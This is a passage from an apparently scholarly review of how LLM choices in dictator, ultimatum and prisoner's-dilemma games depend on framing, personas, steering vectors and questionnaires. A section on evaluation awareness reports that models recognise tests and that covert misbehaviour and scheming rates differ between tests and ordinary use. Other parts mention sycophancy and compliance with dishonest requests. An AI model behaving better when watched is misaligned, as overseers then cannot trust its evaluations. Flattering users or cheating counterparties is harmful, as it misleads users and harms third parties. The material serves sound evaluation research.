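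The descriptions also have to cover different kinds of story. Forty paraphrases of a story about a workplace bonus are a good sample of wordings, but they provide little evidence about how a model behaves in stories about families or arms races. A useful check is to estimate the differences between models from some kinds of story and see whether they hold in a kind that was left out. Dong and colleagues' portability measure is a similar check on the rule that links a model's choices to the payoffs.

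The margin of error should include the variation that comes from the choice of descriptions. Suppose model A gives more than model B by 30, 20, 10, 0 and −10 points in five descriptions, with 200 runs of each description for each model. A's average lead is 10 points. If single answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, a 95% interval that counts only the variation between runs goes from about 8 to 12, which shows that A was more generous on average in these five descriptions. An interval that treats the five as a sample of possible descriptions goes from about −10 to 30, so B could easily have been more generous in a sixth description or a different five.

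Researchers can calculate the second kind of interval by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw whole descriptions at random from the ones they used, allowing repeats, and recalculate the lead each time. The intervals around Affonso's cooperation rates are of the first kind, which treats trials as the sample. Because all the trials of a game share the same description, these intervals can't show how much the rates would change if the games were told as stories.

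## Why do the answers change, and is a change always a fault?

A model's answer can change with the story used to present a task for at least four reasons. The model may recognise a famous game and repeat a published solution, follow the social norm that goes with the story, give the kind of agreeable answer that its training rewarded, or misread the task. Some of these are clearly faults and others may be good judgement, so an evaluator needs to know why an answer changed before calling the change a fault.

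### Four possible causes

Models often recognise textbook problems. When Cook and colleagues described a job search, many models immediately identified it as the McCall search problem, a standard exercise in economics. But recognising the same game can make one model look generous and another selfish. In the researchers' altered dictator game, Phi 4 offered 40%, seemingly relying on what people accept in ultimatum experiments. Gemma 3 offered nothing and explained, "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing," which is the textbook reasoning of a selfish ultimatum proposer.

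A story can also evoke a norm. This would explain why GPT-4 cooperated with a friend in almost every game in Lorè and Heydari's experiment. The reasoning that models wrote in Dong and colleagues' study is also consistent with this explanation. About 96% of the reasoning in the public goods game and 89% in the ultimatum game used the language of fairness, while nearly all the reasoning about lotteries used that of expected value.

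A model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused its choice. Cook and colleagues found that personas generally changed how models justified near-equal offers more than they changed the offers themselves. For example, when they gave Mistral Small 3.1 the persona of Kathleen, an accountant, it offered 45% and explained this in terms of her professional values.

The third possible cause is training. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. Cook and colleagues also describe a study by Salecha and others (2024), in which GPT-4 rated itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when it could detect that its answers might be judged. Such training is a natural explanation for models that withhold criticism when the user is at fault. It is a poor general explanation for generosity, because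 most of the models whose dictator-game offers clearly depended on the recipient gave less to the user than to a fictional player.

Misreading probably matters most in the two-by-two games. Dong and colleagues counted how often a model's choice belonged to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. The models that answered without reasoning made such a choice 64–85% of the time, compared with 99.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning also removed most of the effect of the description in these games.

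Misreading is a less convincing explanation in games about sharing and trust. Dong and colleagues suggest that choices are more stable in games where the reasoning mentions the payoffs more consistently, but their figures don't support this well. The reasoning mentioned 99% of the relevant numbers in the public goods game and 96% in the trust game, yet the description strongly affected choices in both. It mentioned only 73% in the beauty contest, where the description had much less effect. Mentioning the payoffs doesn't show that the models understood them, but it does show that the payoffs weren't overlooked.

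The four causes predict different things, so experiments can separate them:

| Cause | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a known solution | The answer stays the same when a familiar game gets a new rule | Change one payoff in a famous game |
| Following a norm | The answer matches what people consider proper in that story | Have people rate each choice under each story |
| Training to please | The answer favours the person asking | Keep the facts and change which person is the user |
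| Misreading | The model is wrong about the payoffs, and correcting it reduces the effect | Ask what each player would earn, then supply the right figures |

### Changing a model from the inside

Researchers can also look for causes in a model's internal activity. When a language model reads a prompt, each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a list as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea.

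*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* used this technique on Llama-3.1-8B in the dictator game. The researchers compared prompts that differed in one word, which described the model as either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away 49.1% on average as a generous player and 22.1% as a selfish one. It gave 46.4% without a persona, so most of the contrast comes from the word "selfish". The researchers selected the 2,048 features with the largest differences among those that differed in the same direction across nine such pairs of prompts.

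They then tested these features with activation patching, running the model on one prompt while replacing some of its internal values with those recorded under another. One group of 328 features tended to be more active in reasoning problems than in judgements about sentiment or stereotypes. Setting these features to their "selfish" values under the generous prompt lowered giving by 10.3 points, while doing the same with 328 other candidate features chosen at random lowered it by 0.6. The two personas differed by 27 points, so this group accounts for more than a third of the gap.

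The researchers also built a steering vector, a fixed change they could add to the model's internal activity under any prompt. They made it from the differences between the generous and selfish prompts, and used it on prompts without a persona. In the dictator game, it moved giving towards an equal split, and the reversed vector moved giving towards zero. In the trust game, the vector raised the average amount sent from 16.4% to 43.2%, and the reversed vector lowered it to 2.8%. Ultimatum offers and public goods contributions shifted in the same directions.

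The vector also raised the smallest offer that the model would accept as a responder. Generosity alone would not explain this, because refusing an offer hurts both players. A preference for equal shares would explain it, but so would a tendency to name larger numbers, since the larger number was the more generous or fairer answer in all of these games. The researchers checked for this tendency with three short numerical puzzles, and the vector hardly changed the answers. But each puzzle has one right answer, so a weak tendency might not show up. Asking the model how much it would keep would be a stricter check, because the larger number would then be the less generous answer.

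Cook and colleagues steered models in a similar way, without a sparse autoencoder. They wrote pairs of prompts about the currency trade they had used to disguise the dictator game. One prompt in each pair included an instruction to be "rationally optimizing", and the other an instruction to be "fair and equitable". They derived what they call a control vector from the difference between the model's internal states under the two prompts. They then added this vector at various strengths and collected about 100 answers at each.

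In the ordinary dictator game, the vector shifted offers considerably, towards zero when applied in one direction and towards half when applied in the other. Even Gemma 3, which normally gave nothing, moved towards equal splits when the vector was applied at extreme strength. Cook and colleagues show these shifts only as plotted distributions, so their exact size is unclear.

In the currency trade, the vector had only a slight effect, even though it was made from prompts about that trade. If the disguise had only made the model less inclined to be fair, pushing it back towards fairness should have restored much of the giving. The weak effect suggests that the disguise also changed whether the model treated the offer as a question of fairness at all. That would fit the norm explanation, but a stronger push might have produced a different result.

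These experiments show that certain internal changes are enough to change a model's choices, but not that the same changes occur when someone rewrites the story. Patching comes closer to the natural cause than steering does, because it uses values that the model produced under another prompt. In the altruism experiment, though, the other prompt contained a different persona, so the result explains part of the effect of the word "selfish" and not the effect of a story about friends.

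In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) tested whether a single feature could shift the choices of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 across many situations. For each of the "Big Five" personality traits, they wrote 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation and looked for features that distinguished the two. They then strengthened or reversed one feature per trait while the model advised users in a separate set of situations. The table shows how often the model chose the advice that was high in the trait.

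| Trait | Feature reversed | No steering | Feature strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| Conscientiousness | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| Extraversion | 40% | 45% | 66% |
| Neuroticism | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Openness | 52% | 52% | 54% |

Four of the five features shifted the advice in both directions, while the fifth, openness, barely changed it. At least 94% of the answers remained coherent and followed the instructions, which is important to check because steering can simply damage a model. When Zhang and colleagues tried a cruder vector, similar to a control vector, on neuroticism, only 14% of the answers were usable in one direction and 28% in the other.

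The features also affected broader social tasks. For instance, strengthening agreeableness helped with managing anger but hurt performance on some tasks that required self-direction. A model can therefore contain something that works like a disposition, in that one internal change has related effects in many settings. But Zhang and colleagues chose features partly because steering them produced the intended behaviour. The results show that these features can control the model's advice. They don't show that the features normally do so, let alone that they explain why the advice changes between stories.

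A more direct experiment would record a model's feature values while it reads a story about a friend and one about a rival. Researchers could then copy selected values from one reading into the model while it reads the other story, and measure how much of the difference in cooperation disappears.

### Must an aligned model ignore the story?

Dong and colleagues argue that changes between payoff-equivalent descriptions are a sign of misalignment. Their argument has three premises:

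1. The evaluator cares only about the payoffs and other features in x, not about the frame.
2. For each x, exactly one policy (a rule that gives the probability of each choice) is best for the evaluator.
3. An aligned model always follows the policy that is best for the evaluator.

If all three are true, an aligned model follows the same policy under every description with the same x. A model that behaves differently under two such descriptions must do worse than it could under at least one of them, though the argument doesn't show which. Consistency doesn't show that a model is aligned, since a model that always picks the first option in a list may be perfectly consistent and still choose badly.

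The third premise is a definition, so the argument depends on the first two. The first is doubtful if the frame carries useful information. Sher and McKenzie argued, in the case of framing effects in people, that a listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions, because speakers choose their words for a reason. For example, someone who calls a glass half empty suggests that it used to be full.

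In a game, a frame can carry information about the other player. Take a Stag Hunt with R = 5, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, and suppose the other player cooperates with probability p. Then

value of cooperating = 5p

value of defecting = 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2p + 2

Cooperating is better if the other player cooperates with a probability above two thirds. If a friend cooperates with probability 0.9, cooperating is worth 4.5 and defecting 3.8. If a rival cooperates with probability 0.5, the values are 2.5 and 3. A player who cares only about money should therefore cooperate with the friend and defect against the rival, even though the payoff table is the same.

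A defender of the argument can reply that x should include evidence about the other player. This keeps the premise true, but x then differs between the two stories, so the argument no longer requires the same choice in both. An evaluator therefore has to decide which features of a story are relevant.

Experiments make it harder to judge whether a changed answer is a fault, because the researcher has usually invented the story, including any friend or rival in it. When a user mentions a friend, the word "friend" is evidence about a real person. A model that has learned to use such evidence may therefore look inconsistent in an experiment where the friend is invented.

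The second premise fails if several choices are equally good. Suppose an evaluator cares only about the total money two people receive. Every division of $10 has the same total, so a model could give away $5 in one story and $2 in another without doing any worse. Dong and colleagues concede that without a single best policy, a model can vary with the frame and still be perfectly aligned, unless it has to follow a fixed rule for breaking ties.

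The premise of a single best policy also rules out mixing choices, unless something prevents the model from always making the same choice. A policy that mixes several choices has the average value of those choices, so it can be best only if they are tied, and then always making any one of them would be just as good. A model that gives $5 on one run and $4 on the next would therefore fall short of alignment even if the story stayed the same.

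Few evaluators would insist that a model's answers never change. It is more useful to ask how much worse a change makes the outcome. If an evaluator considers offers of 40% and 45% almost equally good, a shift between them hardly matters, even if an experiment detects it reliably. But calculating the loss requires stating what the evaluator wants, which is easy for a lottery but difficult for a gift.

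The argument also assumes a single evaluator. If each party to a quarrel wants only to be told that they were right, a model that agrees with both is aligned with each in turn. Its contradictory answers are a fault only for someone who wants an accurate judgement.

### What people expect of a delegate

The first premise may also be wrong because a model perhaps should behave differently when it acts for someone else. The surveys by Niszczota and Antoniou provide some evidence on this. Participants earned a bonus for guessing the most common rating of each choice, so their answers reflect what they believe others approve of and not only their own opinions.

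In the first survey, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated 11 ways of dividing £10 on a scale from −1 to 1. They rated the equal split highest whether or not it came from a model, but their rating was about 0.20 lower when it did. They also rated a model's giving £4 about 0.21 lower and its giving nothing about 0.10 lower. For gifts of £8 or more, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

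In Niszczota and Antoniou's study, the equal split lost about as much approval as most of the low offers did when a model made the decision instead of a person. Keeping everything lost slightly less, perhaps because its rating had little room to fall. They conclude that people particularly disapprove of low offers from a model, but the pattern looks more like disapproval of leaving the decision to a model than a demand for a different split.

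In the second survey, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it was to refuse various offers in an ultimatum game. They rated refusing more than half of the money 0.12 to 0.17 points more appropriate when the offer came from a model acting for someone. For lower offers, the ratings did not clearly differ. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people don't want a model to be unfair to the person it represents. If so, Llama 3.2 3B did not meet this standard when it advised users to offer 85% or more.

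The surveys measured ratings rather than behaviour, and the differences are small. Niszczota and Antoniou mention an experiment by Borthakur and others (2025) in which people were less likely to refuse generous offers from an AI than from a person. Still, the surveys give a model a reason to be careful about giving away a user's money, but little reason to abandon the equal split. They don't justify a change like that of Llama 3.3 70B, which offered nearly everything when playing for itself but recommended that users offer almost nothing.

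### When is a change a fault?

These objections suggest treating a change as a fault when the person relying on the model would reject the reason for it. To apply this test, the evaluator first has to find the reason, preferably by experiment.

Suppose a model gives $2 less when the recipient's name changes from "Participant 365" to "Employee 47". If the model reacted only to the number, the change is a fault, because the number is no reason to give less. If it took "Employee" to mean that the recipient belonged to the same firm, some users might consider the firm relevant. Changing the number and the noun separately would show which one the model reacted to.

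Suppose a model cooperates with a friend but not with a rival. A user who asks for advice would probably accept this difference because the friend is more likely to cooperate, or because the friendship is worth protecting. That user might object if the model gave the same advice about both people, so a failure to change can also be a fault. But a researcher who has specified a single round and asked for the highest payoff would reject the long-term relationship as a reason. Whether a change is a fault can therefore depend on what someone relies on the model for.

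In the dispute about dinner, a model may side with the child when the child asks and with the mother when the mother asks. Both could accept that the answers differ because their accounts give different facts. If the facts are the same, the only reason is that a different person asked, and anyone who wants to know whether they behaved badly would reject that.

Users' satisfaction is not enough to show that a change in the answer is acceptable, because they can't reject the reason for the change unless they know it. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted the sycophantic model more, but this doesn't show that they would have accepted its answers if they had known it was telling them they were right merely because they were the ones asking.

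The test also leaves out people who don't rely on the model. A user might be happy for a model to treat strangers worse than friends because strangers are less able to retaliate. The user would accept the reason, but the strangers would still have a legitimate complaint.

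## How well do these tests predict what a model does in use?

Suppose a model gives away 48% of the money in a dictator game, and its developer concludes that the model is fair. The developer is assuming that the choice came from a concern for fairness, and so that the game measures fairness at all (construct validity). The developer is also assuming that the result holds outside the test (external validity). For that, the model must show the same concern with real money and real people, and when nothing in its prompt looks like a test, and the version in use must still behave like the version tested.

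### What does a refusal measure?

A model might refuse a low ultimatum offer because it dislikes unfairness, as researchers usually assume, or because its training text contains many reports of people refusing such offers. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested this with an altered game in which two players divide 100 points and a responder who refuses gets 40 points instead of nothing. Twelve small open-weight models each received nine fixed offers between 10 and 50 points, with each offer repeated 20 times. A responder that maximises its points should refuse every offer below 40 in the altered game.

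When refusing an offer paid 40 points, only one of the twelve models consistently chose the larger payoff. R1-Distill, the only one trained to reason at length, refused offers of 10 to 37 points in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorised boundary, because people often refuse offers below about a third of the total. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points, which Bin Tareaf interprets as a failure to respond to the situation.

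Both interpretations assume that a sensible responder cares only about its own points. Suppose the proposer still gets nothing after a refusal. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder with α = 0 and β = 0.2 values a refusal at 40 − (0.2 × 40) = 32, so it refuses 30 and accepts 33, just as Qwen3-32B did. A responder who wants the largest total accepts every offer, because the two players get 100 points in total if it accepts and only 40 if it refuses.

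Some of Qwen3-8B's other choices also fit a concern for the players' combined payoff. It always cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and contributed everything to the pool in a public goods game. However, an instruction to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 percentage points, so these choices are poor evidence of a lasting disposition. The altered game can show that a model responds to its own payoff, but not why it accepts less than it could get. Varying what the proposer receives after a refusal would help to distinguish between the explanations.

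### Asking the model about itself

A questionnaire takes less work to run than a set of games, but it can only replace them if its answers predict behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of questionnaire on 11 models. One measures the Big Five personality traits with general statements, such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The other asks about a particular behaviour, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a risky card game. In people, such specific intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, while the correlation for broad traits rarely exceeds 0.20.

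The models also completed four tasks measuring sycophancy, risk-taking, implicit bias and honesty about their own confidence. They did each task both after the questionnaire in the same conversation and in a new conversation. The first two columns of figures show how strongly answers to the specific questionnaire correlated with behaviour. The last column shows how closely behaviour matched between the two arrangements.

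| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Match between arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The sycophancy result shows that a questionnaire can seem to predict behaviour that it helped to cause by changing the model's context. The models gave fairly similar answers in both arrangements, but they behaved differently with the questionnaire in view than without it. For Qwen 235B, behaviour in the two arrangements correlated at −0.96, so the conditions that made it most sycophantic with the questionnaire in view made it least sycophantic without it.

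For implicit bias, a stronger stated intention to avoid bias was associated with more biased answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. The stated intentions are therefore informative about behaviour, but taking them at face value would lead to the wrong conclusion.

The Big Five questionnaire predicted almost none of the models' behaviour, even within one conversation. Only 3 of its 88 correlations were statistically significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance. With the specific questionnaire, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clear positive correlation across separate conversations when the results for all the tasks were pooled. Giving the models personas made their self-descriptions more stable in most cases, but it did not restore the correlation with behaviour in any of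 the other nine models. Ferraz and colleagues had similarly found that personas changed responders' explanations much more than what they accepted.

These correlations compare different runs of the same model. Kocielnik and colleagues varied the temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version, then checked whether higher scores went with more of the behaviour. Someone choosing between models needs a comparison across models instead. Suppose model A always describes itself as honest and always is, while model B never does and never is. The questionnaire would separate them perfectly, but neither model's runs would show a correlation, because neither model varies. The results are therefore strong evidence against using self-reports to predict how one model will change with context, but weaker evidence about whether self-reports can rank models.

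### Is a human range the right standard?

Evaluators often judge a model by whether its choices look human. Bin Tareaf had two copies of each model play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and compared their cooperation rates with the averages from studies of people, which run from 20% to 50%. None of the twelve models fell within this range. Ten cooperated at least 73% of the time and the other two at most 7%.

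Scoring within the range would not have shown that a model was like a person either. A simple learning program that repeats rewarded actions cooperated 42% of the time without any concept of fairness. Qwen3-14B cooperated 85% of the time with the options in their usual order and about 27% of the time with the order reversed, so it passes or fails depending on which option comes first.

A result outside the human range is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the human figures are group averages. If 35 people out of 100 always cooperate and 65 never do, the average is 35%, but no single person is close to that. Copies of one model are also likely to end up at an extreme. A model that starts by cooperating and then repeats its partner's last move will always cooperate with itself, but might cooperate much less with other partners. Bin Tareaf's result shows that a group of copies is a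 poor substitute for a group of people, but some people may still play as these models do.

Changes over time are more informative than averages. In public goods games, people typically start by contributing about half of their money and end at around 15%. Eight of the eleven models with enough data contributed close to the human average in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start. Letting players pay to punish each other raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that could be compared. A researcher who used these models to predict how a punishment rule would affect people could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

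Human behaviour is a sensible standard for that kind of simulation, but the comparison has to cover the spread of individual choices as well as the average. The standard also depends on which people were tested. The experiments behind Bin Tareaf's figures mostly used university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, and ultimatum offers and refusals vary considerably between cultures.

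Matching human behaviour makes little sense as a standard for an assistant. People's falling contributions leave the whole group poorer, and few users would want an agent to copy the decline. A better standard is what the people who rely on the agent, and those it deals with, would consider proper. Niszczota and Antoniou asked something closer to this in their surveys. An agent still has to take human behaviour into account, for example when it advises a user on an offer that another person may refuse.

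### From a game to a negotiation

The dictators in List's experiment handled real dollars, whereas a model's $10 is only a number in a prompt, and nobody gains or loses money when the model gives it away. An agent that negotiates a contract or buys supplies affects other people's money. It also works through a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions, and it has more choices than a player in a game. It can ask the user for guidance, look up a price or walk away. The rate at which a model cooperates when given two fixed options does not measure how often it would do any of these.

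Instructions may matter more than the model's default choice. Affonso cites a study by Köbis and others in which language-model agents complied with dishonest requests 79–98% of the time, compared with 42% for people acting as agents. A model that splits money evenly by default could still cheat a counterparty when its user asks it to, so a fairness test for agents has to include users who want something unfair.

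Some evidence suggests that models differ in more realistic tasks. Affonso also describes an experiment by Allouah and others with shopping agents. One fitness tracker received 45% of purchases when Claude Sonnet 4 did the shopping and 6% when GPT-5.1 did. The experiment shows that the choice of model can matter a great deal to a seller, but it does not show that a game would have predicted the difference.

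The direct test would be to measure the same models in a game and in a realistic negotiation, then correlate the results. Affonso's study covers only games, and he lists natural-language negotiation with real stakes as untested. Cooperation in his dilemmas was not associated with smaller demands even in his abstract bargaining games, so an evaluator can't assume that it carries over to negotiating a contract.

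Such a test would need many models. To be statistically distinguishable from zero, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 with ten models, or about 0.40 with 25. These thresholds assume the models are independent. The four larger Claude models in Affonso's study cooperated at nearly the same rate, so they add less information than four unrelated models would.

*AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by a large group of social and computer scientists, recommends describing the preferences inferred from games as "as-if" objectives. For example, the statement that a model acts as if it put some weight on a partner's payoff summarises its choices in the contexts tested and can be used to predict its choices in others. On this view, those predictions have to be tested for each kind of use. Measures of people's attitudes to risk predict their behaviour outside the laboratory to some extent,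 but models may be more or less stable than people.

### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can change what the model chooses, as can other parts of the context, such as a friendly label or a new role. Unlike those, it may be present in most tests and absent from most ordinary use, so changing the test's story may not remove it.

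*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) brings together evidence from the developers' own reports. Anthropic searched its models' internal activity for signs that they recognised they were being tested, and found such signs in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, 16% of a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations. In one alignment test, Claude Opus 4.7's output mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts, so reading a model's output may miss many cases. The comparison with real conversations is imperfect because coding problems also differ from everyday chats in subject.

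Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research provide better evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Covert misbehaviour increased when they suppressed the model's reasoning about whether it was in a test, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

ED = rate of the behaviour in test-like contexts − rate in contexts like ordinary use

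with the task and the scoring rule held the same. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer claims that it will scheme in at most 10% of cases in use. If being in a test lowers the rate by 20 points, ED is −20 and the rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%. The model passes the test and breaks the limit.

They also prove that an average over both kinds of context can't reveal the difference in behaviour between them. A model that behaves well in every test and never in use has the same 50% average as one that behaves well half the time in both. An evaluator therefore has to report the two rates separately, as with two arrangements of option labels.

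For economic games, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A model that recognises a test of generosity might give more to make a good impression, or it might treat the game as an exercise and give nothing, which is the textbook answer. Recognition may also make no difference. Bin Tareaf asked twelve models, outside the games, whether they could name the experiment from its instructions. Their answers did not predict how they played, but twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Recognising a famous game is also not quite the same as recognising a test.

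Measuring the differential requires a version of the task that could occur in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues call a claim "undetermined" if its task exists only as a test, and a dictator game with an anonymous "Participant 365" is arguably such a task. An evaluator could hide the same payoffs in an agent's daily work, for example by having it divide a bonus pool while answering email. But this also changes the story, which could alter the model's choice even if removing the signs of a test had no effect. The evaluator could separate the two effects by keeping the office story and adding or removing only the signs of a test.

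If a model exploits a trusting partner during a test, the test shows that it can do so under those conditions, even if nobody has measured whether it behaves differently when it thinks someone is checking. Without that measurement, a claim that it does so in 5% of cases is much less reliable, because the rate may depend on what the model believes.

### Estimating a hidden tendency

A model's score in a game depends on both its tendencies and the demands of the task. Psychologists often separate the two by estimating a hidden quantity for each person and a difficulty for each question. In the standard model for abilities, more ability always raises the chance of success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this doesn't suit propensities, their term for systematic tendencies in behaviour, because too much of a tendency can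 be as harmful as too little. An adviser in the ultimatum game can fail a user by recommending an offer of 2%, which people refuse, or 100%, which leaves the user with nothing.

They therefore give each task an ideal band, from a lower limit L to an upper limit H, and each model a propensity θ. The probability of success is

P = σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(H − θ)) / σ(ar)²

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), r is half the width of the band, and a controls how sharply success falls at the edges. The division makes P equal to 1 in the middle of the band. For a band from −1 to 1 with a = 2.7, a model with θ = 0 always succeeds, one with θ = 1 succeeds about 57% of the time, and one with θ = 2 only about 7%.

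For example, a model that prefers red may have to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, so the band is narrow. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge the band for each task, then found the θ that made each model's successes and failures most likely.

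Researchers measured four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, avoiding company, and making claims about things the model doesn't know. They used system prompts to push 12 models towards either extreme at several strengths. For most models and tendencies, the strength of the push had a correlation of at least 0.9 with θ, the estimated level of the tendency. The method can therefore detect a tendency that a prompt has created. This result doesn't establish that a model's θ without such a prompt stays the same in other contexts.

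Researchers trained a program to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. On six existing benchmarks, adding information about propensities to information about abilities raised AUROC by 0.019 on average when the program had not seen the benchmark before. When it had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015 and not statistically significant.

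Even the larger gain is indirect evidence for the hidden quantity, because the program, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe the procedure, received ratings of what each question demanded, not the θ estimated for the model. The result suggests that these ratings help predict which questions a model will get wrong. A stricter test would estimate θ for several models on one set of tasks and use it to predict which models would fail on another set.

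The four tendencies do not include fairness or cooperation. Romero, Li and colleagues extend the method to 28 propensities, including cooperativeness and altruism, in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026). GPT-4o wrote the battery's 8,376 multiple-choice items. The researchers have so far checked only the items and have not estimated any model's propensities, so there are no predictions to test yet. For the check, GPT-5.1 judged each item's band without seeing the intended one. Its judgement matched the intended band exactly for 30.5% of the items and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%. For cooperativeness items, 62.1% matched exactly.

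Cooperativeness in the battery also differs from cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Each item states a goal, and the correct answer is the one that serves it. In one example that defines the scale, a drone has to lift a heavy beam and can either join five other drones or try alone. An agent scores 0 if it cooperates when joint work helps the goal and declines when it doesn't. An agent that defects in a one-shot dilemma because it was told to earn as much as possible could therefore score 0, which the battery treats as unbiased, while having the lowest possible cooperation rate in a game study.

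### How long does a result last?

Developers replace their models often, and a new version can behave very differently from the last. The table shows cooperation rates from Affonso's study for three lines of smaller models. All eight models faced the same range of partners, so the choice of partners can't explain the changes.

| Line | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o: 50.3% | GPT-4.1: 38.5% | GPT-5: 6.3% |
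| OpenAI Nano | none | GPT-4.1: 15.1% | GPT-5: 1.5% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5: 28.5% | Gemini 3: 56.8% |

The ranking of the two developers reversed over time. The oldest Mini model cooperated 42 points more than the oldest Flash model, but the newest Mini model cooperated about 50 points less than the newest Flash model. A company that had chosen the more cooperative developer at the start and accepted every upgrade would have ended up with the less cooperative model.

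In Affonso's games, GPT-4o Mini defected about 50% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 94%, so a company moving from the first to the second would get a model that defects almost twice as often. Affonso exaggerates when he writes that it would defect 33 times more often. That figure comes from comparing how often GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano cooperated. The change is still large, but it may be different in games with a story, which Affonso's did not have.

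*AI Behavioral Science* cites work by Betley and others, who trained a model further on a single narrow task and found that its answers to unrelated questions became broadly misaligned. A developer's list of changes to a model is therefore a poor guide to whether its choices in games or negotiations have shifted.

*AI Behavioral Science* calls findings about proprietary models "dated observations of a moving target". It recommends that researchers publish the exact model version, date and full prompts, rerun a fixed set of tests over time, and repeat important results on open-weight models, whose versions don't change. It also recommends a sensitivity profile, which shows how much a result changes across many wordings and formats.

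Open-weight models make results easier to reproduce, but they are often not the models people care about most. Bin Tareaf's twelve models all run on one consumer graphics card, and he states that his results don't establish how frontier models behave. Affonso tested larger models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but ran each of them only once per combination of game and opponent, so the estimates for individual models are less precise. Claude Opus 4.7 has already succeeded one of these models, Claude Opus 4.6, and his cooperation rates don't directly measure how the newer model plays.
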